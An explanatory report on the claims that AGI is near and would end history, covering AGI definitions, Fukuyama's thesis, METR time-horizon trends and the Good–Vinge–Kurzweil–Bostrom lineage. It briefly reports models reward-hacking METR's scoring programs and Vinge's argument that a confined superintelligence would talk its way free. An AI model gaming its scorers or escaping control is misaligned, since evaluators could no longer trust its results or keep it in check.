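# The claims that AGI is imminent and that it would end history

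## What is claimed: AGI soon, and an end of history

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means artificial intelligence that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Earlier systems could do little beyond a single task, such as playing chess or reading a scan. For decades most researchers treated AGI as a remote goal, but the heads of the leading AI companies now expect it within a few years. By March 2025, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had described AGI as "coming into view", though Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, reported that many researchers considered such talk marketing. According to Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that "powerful AI", his term for something close to AGI, might appear in as little as one to two years.

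That claim is about when AGI will arrive. People often add a second claim, that AGI would end some very long process. Depending on the speaker, it would end scarcity, invention, the contest between political systems, or human control of the planet.

The claim that AGI is imminent and the claim that it would end history could each be true without the other. AGI could arrive next year but spread through firms and ministries as slowly as electricity did, without ending history. It could also arrive only in 2090 and end history then. Some people have been more confident in the end-of-history claim than in any particular account of how AI would develop. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), for example, cites the computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who in 1983 was surer that machines would transform the human condition than of how they would do it technically.

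### The chain that joins them

Those who hold both claims usually get from the first to the second in four steps.

1. AGI arrives within years.
2. AGI speeds up AI research. Copies of the system do the work of the people who built it, and the better systems that result do it again (recursive self-improvement). If each round goes faster than the last, the result is an intelligence explosion.
3. Economic growth leaves its historical range. World output grows by about 3% a year now; "explosive" growth would mean tens of percent.
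4. Technology or politics reaches a final state, after which nothing fundamental changes.

Each step down the list adds a premise. AGI would make AI research much faster only if that research depends mostly on thinking, and much less on chips, electricity and experiments that can't be sped up. Faster research would then lead to explosive growth only if the rest of the economy has few bottlenecks, meaning tasks that AI does not speed up and that hold back everything waiting on them.

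The last step, from fast growth to an end of history, is the strangest. An economy that grows by 30% a year changes more in a decade than ours does in a lifetime, which seems to mean more history. Fast growth leads to a final state only with some further assumption. For example, the stock of possible discoveries might be finite, so that fast growth uses it up, or whoever controls the AI at the decisive moment might be able to prevent everyone else from changing the arrangement later.

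Each of these extra premises makes the whole claim less likely. Someone who gives each of the four steps an 80% chance, assuming the steps before it hold, should give the whole chain about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). At 70% a step, the chance falls to 24%. These numbers are only illustrative, and the chance that history ends in this way could be higher than the chance of the whole chain, since a regime might entrench itself with AI well short of AGI.

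Amodei accepts much of the list, but not all of it. He accepts the first step. On the second, AI that builds better AI, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI, although writing code is only part of research. Amodei had addressed this step in a footnote to his October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote that it would probably happen but would have a smaller effect than readers might imagine, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. He listed the obstacles: cells and clinical trials run at their own speed, some questions lack data, some systems are chaotic, people have laws and habits, and physics sets limits. He therefore rejected both the idea that the world would be transformed within seconds or days and the idea that better-than-human intelligence would add very little.

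His "dream scenario" was annual growth of 20% in the developing world, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology, though he said this would not happen by default. Part of that growth would be catching up, as East Asian economies did when they sustained about 10% a year in the late twentieth century, so he was not claiming that growth in the richest economies would leave its historical range. As for a final political state, he thought the triumph of liberal democracy "perhaps not even likely" without great sacrifice.

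Fisher and Severini argue that such disputes are fundamentally about how history and technology work, and only secondarily about the machines. That seems right for the later steps, where there is nothing to measure yet. It is less convincing for the first step, on which there is a lot of data, provided people agree on what they are measuring.

### What counts as AGI

IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* notes that experts have not agreed on a definition of AGI. The definitions in use differ enough to shift a forecast by years.

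The economic definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is attractive because work has a price, so one can in principle check whether a system meets it, but in practice the wording is ambiguous. Nursing, plumbing and farming are economically valuable, so a system confined to a computer might fail however clever it was. "Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages. The standard also changes over time, because once machines do a task cheaply, its price falls, and with it the task's share of what the economy values. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the term more loosely, for systems "generally smarter than humans", a description a system could meet without doing any job.

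Amodei dislikes the term AGI because he finds it imprecise and full of science-fiction baggage. He prefers "powerful AI", which he thinks would probably resemble today's language models. These are neural networks that learn to predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text and can, as a result, converse, write and program. Powerful AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It would use a computer in all the ways a remote worker does, and carry out tasks lasting days or weeks without supervision, asking for clarification when needed. It would have no body, though it could operate laboratory equipment and robots. There would be millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, either separately or together. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

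This definition sets a higher bar for intellect than OpenAI's charter does, and a lower one for physical work. It also includes part of the chain's second step in the first. Anyone who accepts that millions of tireless prizewinners exist has already accepted that there is a large research workforce, and can dispute only how much that workforce could get done.

The most common definition of AGI is parity: AI that can do nearly every cognitive task about as well as people can. Readers can assume this meaning wherever "AGI" appears without another definition. Fisher and Severini adopt a version of it (AI that matches or surpasses human-level intelligence "across a range of different tasks") and admit that they have nothing very precise in mind. IBM's explainer sets the standard at an average person, whom a system could equal years before it equalled the best specialist in each field. Parity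 also requires breadth, so a system that proves new theorems but cannot reliably manage a diary has not reached it. Some people hold that AGI is already here, and much of that dispute depends on which definition they use.

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses its next action, uses tools such as a browser or a code editor, and works through many steps towards a goal. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems with each other or with people. Benchmark scores are fairly direct evidence about parity, but payrolls and output would be better evidence about whether a system meets OpenAI's definition. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every field. AGI need not be superintelligent, though Amodei's version comes close.

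### The phrase before AI

Philosophers wrote about the "end of history" long before anyone applied the phrase to computers. In an afterword published by openDemocracy, the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who made the phrase famous, traced it to Hegel and, in its more popular form, to Marx. According to Fukuyama, Hegel was the first philosopher to understand human history as one coherent process of development, in which reason gradually unfolds and freedom expands. Such a process can have an endpoint, and reaching it would be the end of history in this sense.

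Hegel describes history's destination less clearly than the fame of the idea suggests. VoegelinView's *Freeing Hegel from Kojève* criticizes him for never clearly defining the freedom he had in mind or explaining what drives history forward. The more definite picture, in which history ends in a universal state, comes mostly from Alexandre Kojève, a Russian-born philosopher who lectured on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alexandre Kojève* says that he interpreted Hegel using Marx's materialism and Heidegger's account of time, and that many leading French intellectuals attended his lectures.

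Fukuyama took the idea from Kojève but gave it a different ending. In the summer of 1989, with communism visibly failing, Fukuyama (1989) suggested in *The End of History?* that the world might be witnessing "the end point of mankind's ideological evolution", with Western liberal democracy as the final form of government. He said in the same passage that events would continue.

Readers missed this. In the book that followed, *The End of History and the Last Man*, Fukuyama (1992) recalled critics who had cited the fall of the Berlin Wall, the killings around Tiananmen Square and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait as proof that history was continuing. He replied that he had meant History as a single process of development from one form of society to another. His thesis was about whether anyone would think of a better system, and wars, coups and elections could continue indefinitely without that happening.

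In the interview *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, Walker identifies a second common misreading of Fukuyama, that he expected democracy to reach every country soon. Fukuyama sides with Hegel against Kojève in thinking that there would still be wars at the end of history, because people want struggle and risk for their own sake. He told Walker that his thesis would have failed if in fifty years China were the leading power and everybody wanted to copy it, and he thought the world was "halfway there".

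In Fukuyama's view, history cannot end while technology keeps developing, because technology changes which political systems can survive. He thinks heavy industry favoured central power, and the internet broke up the shared facts on which democracies rely. By this reasoning, an AGI that accelerated invention would delay the end of history, and only an AGI that left nothing to invent could bring it about.

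### What would end

In discussions of AI, the phrase "end of history", or the idea behind it, can mean at least five different things, and an argument for one rarely supports the others.

The mildest claim is that scarcity and work will end. If machines do everything more cheaply than people, material want and paid labour could both disappear. Amodei expects that in the long run AI will be so capable and so cheap that "our current economic setup will no longer make sense". But he compares this change to the earlier shifts from hunting to farming and from feudalism to industry, which makes it one more transition in a series. Fukuyama does not believe work will end. Japan offers a loose precedent for what people might do if it did. Walker recounts that Kojève visited in 1959 and saw the country's long internal peace as an example of a society already past the end of history, whose upper class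 had turned its ambitions to flower arranging and Noh theatre.

The end of invention is a separate idea. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, because the machine would make the rest. That would end only human invention, and history could become very eventful afterwards. In a stronger version, discovery itself runs out once civilisation has nearly every capability that physics allows, a condition the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls technological maturity.

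A permanent political order is the sense of "the end of history" closest to Fukuyama's. His final state lasts because people run out of better ideas, whereas an order secured by AI might last because its opponents had no chance of winning. This is usually called lock-in, and it could preserve a bad system as easily as a good one.

The end of history could also mean the end of the human era, through extinction, handing control to machines, or a merger of people and machines like the one the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects in the 2040s. This doesn't fit Hegel's scheme, which assumes that human beings are still there to enjoy the result.

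The last sense is a limit on prediction. Fisher and Severini quote a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann about an approaching "singularity" beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". One reading treats the singularity as an event horizon, a point past which present-day forecasters cannot see. On that reading, only the ability to forecast is sure to end. This sense is also hard to reconcile with the others, because forecasters who cannot see past a certain date have no basis for claiming that what follows will be abundant or permanent.

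### Who says "end of history"

Among the heads of AI companies, Amodei invokes the end of history most clearly. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he recalls Fukuyama's "final triumph of liberal democracy" and remarks that it "hasn't happened yet". He then sketches a strategy in which a coalition of democracies gains a lead in powerful AI, uses it for military superiority, and offers to share the benefits with countries that join. This "could optimistically lead to an 'eternal 1991'", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In that world, democracies would keep the upper hand and Fukuyama's dreams would come true. This hope is conditional and depends on power as well as persuasion, so it differs from Fukuyama's 1989 thesis.

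*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026), a critical reading of Amodei's essay and one by Altman, interprets the phrase as a world where liberal democracy "has permanently prevailed". Amodei's word "eternal" partly supports this reading, but it leaves out his "could" and his warning that victory is far from assured.

Elsewhere the companies use different language. OpenAI's charter discusses benefit to all humanity and a competitive race, but contains no claim about a final state. In the line Barkett quotes from Altman's essay, humanity is at the doorstep of "the next leap in prosperity", which doesn't imply a final one. The critics' main complaint is about inevitability rather than an ending. Barkett objects that both essays present AGI as historically inevitable, and the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* objects to talk that makes the industry's present course look unavoidable. So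 "end of history" is mostly an observer's label for several claims that their proponents make separately and in other words. Walker's title reverses the idea, suggesting that AGI might start History again.

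## The case that AGI is near

Most heads of the large AI companies expect AGI soon, but their dates refer to different achievements. In a September 2025 interview with the German newspaper Die Welt, reported by Fortune, Altman said he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no models that could do things "that we ourselves cannot do". He also thought it plausible that within a couple of years AI would make scientific discoveries that people couldn't make on their own, which would start to feel to him like superintelligence. His 2030 date is therefore for AI that beats people at some important things, and he acknowledged that such an AI could still fail at things people find easy.

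Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, predicted the earliest date. In the same article, Fortune paraphrased him as expecting AI to surpass the smartest human in 2026. On 21 November 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he credited a new mathematical proof to "super intelligence", as though it had already arrived.

Amodei hedges more than the headlines about him suggest. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he gave an estimate of one to two years for powerful AI but added that it "could also be considerably further out". He saw a "decent chance" of the early date and a "very strong chance" that powerful AI would come in the next few years.

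Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, estimated in 2026 that AI was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI, and he expected AGI within a couple of years. R&D World reported that by AGI he meant AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person does at a computer. He expected AGI to remain "jagged", superhuman at some tasks and poor at some basic ones.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has been more cautious. In 2025 he estimated that AGI was five to ten years away, and in January 2026 he gave it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of the decade. He also uses the strictest definition, a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have. The difference in definitions probably explains part of the gap between his forecast and Brockman's.

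Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made a claim about superintelligence rather than AGI, writing in a post on 22 November 2026 that it "is arriving" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). He gave no year, but said that what people did over the next twelve months would have great consequences.

### A chart of task lengths

Amodei bases his forecast on scaling laws, which he and his co-founders were among the first to document. When developers add computing power and training tasks, AI systems improve predictably at nearly every measured cognitive skill. He writes that capabilities have climbed smoothly, even though every few months the public decides that AI has stalled or that some breakthrough has changed everything. Three years before his essay, AI struggled with elementary school arithmetic. By January 2026, some of the strongest engineers he had met were having AI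 do almost all their coding. If this exponential improvement continues, which he says "is not certain", AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years.

Testing an argument like this requires a scale with no maximum score, because most benchmarks stop being informative once models approach 100%. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposed measuring AI in units of human working time instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, the 50% time horizon, which METR estimates as follows.

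1. People with relevant expertise attempt a set of tasks in software and AI research. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out which of several files is a script. The longest take a working day or more. METR pays people extra for speed or success and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task, as emptysqua.re explains.
2. AI models attempt the same tasks, with no time limit and a generous allowance of text.
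3. For each model, METR fits a curve of success against task length. In its simplest form, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
4. When t equals h, the formula gives exactly one half. That length is the model's 50% time horizon.
5. METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates on a logarithmic scale. Points along a straight line mean that the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

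A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
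| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first five values come from METR (2026), which revised the whole series in January under the name Time Horizon 1.1. In March METR corrected its model again and lowered the recent values by up to 20%.

The horizon's doubling time depends on the start date and the choice of tasks. METR's January revision puts it at 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the estimates for GPT-4 dropped and those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) used the older suite and found doubling times of about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically.

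Some people who find the recent pace alarming expect it to slow. *METR Time Horizons* puts the pace at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, but predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Part of the recent spending has gone to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Companies could multiply that spending quickly only while it was a small share of the total. The post still says the current rate suggests AGI in about three years.

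### Extending the line

To turn the chart into a date, one has to choose a task length that would count as AGI. The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of that length divided by the current horizon. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 13.9 times the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6, or 3.8 doublings. A working year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4. Counting from February 2026, the arithmetic gives these dates:

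| Task length | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 11 months (early 2027) | 16 months (mid-2027) | 24 months (early 2028) |
| One working year | 22 months (late 2027) | 32 months (autumn 2028) | 48 months (early 2030) |

All six dates fall between early 2027 and early 2030, which is a large part of the chart's appeal. Someone who rejects the fastest doubling time and requires a task twelve times as long still gets a date by early 2030. Extending the task to a whole career of 80,000 hours adds only 5.3 more doublings, which puts the date in 2029 on the fastest line and late 2032 on the slowest.

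But no definition of AGI includes a task length. One month is a sensible threshold if a year's project is mostly a chain of month-long tasks, because an AI that can do a month's work can then do nearly all of it. If long projects need abilities that short ones don't test, such as learning a job over time or noticing that the original goal was wrong, even a very long horizon on METR's kind of task might not be enough. The chart can't show which is true, because the goal of each task is already set.

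By mid-November 2026, the best models should have been able to handle tasks of about 110 hours on the 89-day line, 54 hours on the 131-day line and 33 hours on the 196-day line. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the most powerful available models could handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that estimate refers to 50% success, progress since February has been closer to the 196-day line. But Todd's figure is a conversion from one index to another, and nobody has measured it directly.

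### How far to trust the line

The first weakness is that the extrapolation starts from the longest tasks, where METR has little data. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. As a result, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from under 3 hours to more than 12. METR considers any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable when measured with these tasks, and strong models now complete most of the tasks in the set.

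Reward hacking, in which a model passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the program that scores it, adds to the uncertainty. Counting these runs as successes rather than failures raises the model's horizon. Few tasks in the suite are hard enough to separate the best models, so a handful of disputed runs can change their results substantially. METR removed or rewrote some easily hacked tasks in its January revision, but new models can find other flaws.

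Estimates of how long the tasks take people are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for failed human attempts and for times that METR had estimated from few people or none. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons changed more, and a consistent error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is only 1.2 doublings, or four to eight months. It would matter more if METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, because that could change the doubling time itself, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

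Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether multiplying the time a task takes a human by a given factor always adds the same difficulty for AI. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that difficulty barely rises from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the easier range in 2024 and early 2025, so a trend line fitted to data since 2024 could overstate the pace of progress. Later models weaken this objection, because the horizon doubled roughly every 100 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already at an hour, and Claude Opus 4.6 a year later.

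A 50% success rate is also a poor standard for work that people need to rely on. When GPT-5 came out, its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% and just over one hour at 80%. A one-hour horizon must double more than seven times to reach a working month, so requiring 80% success on tasks that take a working month delays the date by about as much as requiring 50% success on tasks that take a working year.

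Defenders can reply that a model may try again. If it has a 50% chance of completing a task, two independent attempts will produce at least one success 75% of the time, and three attempts 87.5%. Retrying works well when a computer can check the answer, as in much programming and mathematics. It helps less when the attempts fail for the same reason, or when checking the work takes as long as doing it.

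The most damaging comparison is with real work. Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use in their own research. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and broken tools. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours at the same success rate. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a problem, and a specialist who knows the code can be as much as ten times faster, but Naam finds gaps of more than thirtyfold. An earlier critique, Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, pointed out that no model had passed 30% on the messier half of METR's original tasks, the half closest to ordinary software work.

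A constant gap would delay AGI without preventing it. Overcoming even a hundredfold gap would take fewer than seven doublings, or about 20 months at the fastest pace and 43 at the slowest. Naam accepts that exponential growth would soon overcome a constant gap, but he argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

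OpenAI's own summary in *Research acceleration* (2026) is more encouraging. It estimates that the company's agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. Both descriptions could be accurate, since they concern different success rates and periods. The Russian technology site ixbt.com, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, the success rates understate the progress.

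Other measures are rising too. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on it, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. The leading score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024 by Epoch's estimate, and by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of the index, according to the same ixbt.com article. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days, which almost exactly matches METR's figure for the period since 2023. The agreement is reassuring, but the rule comes from METR's own sample of models, so the two measures aren't fully independent.

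Progress has also been faster than some forecasts predicted. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a harder test, in which models must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the forecasters had expected time horizons of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They later estimated that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, already had a horizon of roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because the model solved nearly all the tasks, as it did in METR's suite.

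### More computing power, used better

Under scaling laws, each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying the computing power used, so steady progress requires computing power to grow exponentially.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models had been growing four to five times a year. It also estimated that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which is a gain of 2.8 times a year. Together, these estimates imply that "effective" computing power is multiplied by 11 to 14 each year. Four years at that rate would multiply it by more than ten thousand.

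Companies are still increasing their spending. According to Lichtenberg, Meta expects capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, and has raised the low end of its range at every quarterly report since January, when it was $115 billion. Efficiency is also improving. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, about ten weeks after its predecessor. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, the new model scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. This is the cost of running the model, which can fall for reasons unrelated to training, but a lower running cost lets companies use more copies for longer.

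No budget or power grid can grow fourfold every year for long. Soon after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had built more advanced models but lacked the infrastructure to release them. Epoch AI judged in 2024 that chips, electricity and data would probably allow training runs to keep growing at their historical pace until about 2030, which gives this version of the argument a rough deadline. If AGI hasn't arrived by the time the growth of computing power slows, progress will depend more on better methods, and a date some years later becomes much more plausible.

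Amodei answers that AI will increasingly supply the better methods itself. In January 2026, he thought AI might be one to two years from building its successors autonomously. In November, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI's help. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Naam describes an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

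### Know-how, plumbing and experiment

In a post of 22 November 2026, Wang argues from AI's progress in mathematics that models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate all AI research. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 solved some of the hardest questions in the AIME, an American competition for high school students. Less than two years later, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, made with Claude. Wang thinks AI research is "much less intellectually demanding" than that proof.

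In a passage quoted by TheWrap, he wrote that AI still needs "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation" to surpass people in every field, and that the obstacle is "no longer intelligence". Plumbing means connecting a model to the data, software and equipment that a job requires. On this view, a hospital or a chip factory is hard for AI mainly because much of what its staff know was never written down and its systems don't work together. Companies know how to work on those problems, and solving each one makes the same model useful in another field without any advance in intelligence.

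This is a serious argument, because people used to treat research mathematics as one of the last things a machine would do. Its weak step is the inference from mathematics to research in general. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so a model can make an enormous number of attempts and keep the ones that work. Nobody can check a choice of research direction that way, and it may take months to find out whether the choice was right.

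*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports METR's latest tests of public models on abilities relevant to AI research. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress on tasks with automatic checks remained exponential, but models were weaker where the work called for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

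Judgment has been improving, though. On the evaluation-design tasks, METR rated models "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. So the case for a near date is strongest for programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. For other work, it depends on how much of the models' skill at checkable tasks carries over.

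Experimentation may also be a larger obstacle than its place at the end of Wang's list suggests. AI experiments mostly need chips and time, and companies can buy more chips. But medical research needs clinical trials, which Amodei himself counts among the obstacles. Wang's argument therefore better supports the claim that AI will soon do most AI research than the claim that it will soon surpass people "in every field".

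Wang also doesn't treat the date as fixed. After the reaction to his post, he wrote that "this path is not inevitable", citing Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for months and Mark Zuckerberg's call for laboratories to spend most of their computing power on serving customers rather than on AI that improves itself. That would leave less computing power for the next generation of models, and the doubling times measured since 2024 would no longer be a reliable basis for predicting progress.

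## The case that AGI would end history

The argument that AGI would end history is much older than today's language models. People usually trace it to von Neumann's remark about a "singularity". The evidence for the remark is one sentence in an obituary by his friend Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. In it, Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology but didn't record who said what or mention machines that think. Computerwoche's *QuickStudy* dates the conversation to 1958, a year after von Neumann's death. Ulam also wrote that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were right, but that the calamity he considered extremely likely soon afterwards never came.

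In his 1955 Fortune essay *Can we survive technology*, von Neumann worried that technology had outgrown the planet. He argued that the industrial revolution had stayed safe by spreading over ever more territory, and that by the middle of the twentieth century it was running out of room. His "singularity" was therefore probably a remark about technology in general, which later writers connected to AI.

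### The last invention

In 1951, Alan Turing expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long and at some stage to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Good (1962), who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, described a more definite mechanism. He thought the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more, but going from there to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. People could educate that machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, and science would then develop explosively.

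The famous version of the argument is three sentences long and comes from Good (1966), a paper usually dated 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". When its steps are written out, his argument has five premises and a proviso.

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine. For this to be true, machines must be capable of every kind of human thought. An AI that is brilliant at mathematics but can't run a project doesn't meet the definition.
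2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. Nobody disputes this, but building better machines also takes factories, prototypes and tests. The argument needs thinking to be the scarce part.
3. A better designer produces a better machine. The first ultraintelligent machine is the best that people could manage, so a designer superior to people should be able to improve on it. That requires room for improvement: the first machine can't already be close to the best possible.
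4. Each new machine repeats the step, and the gains don't fade too quickly. If every round brought half the improvement of the round before, all the rounds together would add up to only twice the first gain.
5. Skill at designing machines carries over to invention in general. Without this, there could be an explosion in computer design while medicine still waited for its trials.
6. The proviso is that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

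If all six hold, the machine is the last invention that people "need ever make". They could still invent things for pleasure.

Good's proviso is peculiar because it relies on the machine itself to explain how to control it, and anyone who accepts that explanation must already trust the machine. People often omit the proviso when they quote him, as organism.earth's collection *All quotes from Irving John Good's* does, which makes his claim unconditional. Muehlhauser (2012) restored the condition, arguing that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

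Good himself was more afraid of delay. He wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that one would exist before 2000.

### The end of the human era

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, complained that Good had not pursued the "most disturbing consequences" of his idea. Vinge thought the machine Good described would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. To argue that it could not be confined, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than their prisoners. Over years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also set them free. Vinge argued that building strict rules into the machine would fail too, because the rules would make it less capable and competitors would build unrestricted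 machines. He expected competition to defeat a worldwide ban as well.

Vinge concluded that the human era would end shortly after superhuman intelligence appeared, and said he would be surprised if it appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He expected change to be fast by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a design by letting animals live or die. People can test ideas in their heads, which for many problems is thousands of times faster, and machines would run the same tests faster still. Vinge admitted that he had only analogies to offer for what would follow. This analogy works best where the thinker already has an accurate model of the world, because without one somebody still has to do the experiment.

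The human era could end without human extinction. Vinge's best hope was that people would become their own successors. Two of his four routes to superhuman intelligence involve enhancing people, either by connecting them closely to computers or by improving their brains biologically.

In Vinge's account, history would come to rest only if superhuman intelligence never arrived. In that case, hardware improvements would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work they required. The result would probably look like a golden age, but it would also be "an end of progress", much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

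### Accelerating returns and technological maturity

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil turned the argument into a numerical forecast. He proposed a "law of accelerating returns", in which people use each generation of technology to build the next, so progress speeds up. When one kind of computing hardware nears its limit, as vacuum tubes did, another replaces it and computing power keeps growing. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which would give the twenty-first century about 20,000 years of progress at the rate in 2000.

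The arithmetic roughly works. Ten doublings multiply the rate by 1,024. Counting each decade at its closing rate gives 20,460 years, and using the opening rate gives 10,230. But progress has no agreed unit. Kurzweil's best evidence was the falling price of computation, and treating that as a measure of progress in general is an assumption. He dated the singularity to 2045. He expected intelligence to spread through the universe long after that, until it had put all suitable matter and energy to use, which would be a final stage of a kind.

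Bostrom gives a clearer reason to expect an end to history. He conjectures that, unless research effectively stops, civilisation will eventually reach technological maturity, when it has every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. This requires that the number of important capabilities be finite and that someone survive long enough to acquire them all. The argument doesn't depend on AGI, because human researchers would also reach maturity given enough time, though AGI would bring it sooner, perhaps far sooner. Much of history would also continue after maturity, since people could still quarrel, fall in love and change governments. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks how people might find meaning in a world where technology has solved the practical problems.

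### Altman's two essays

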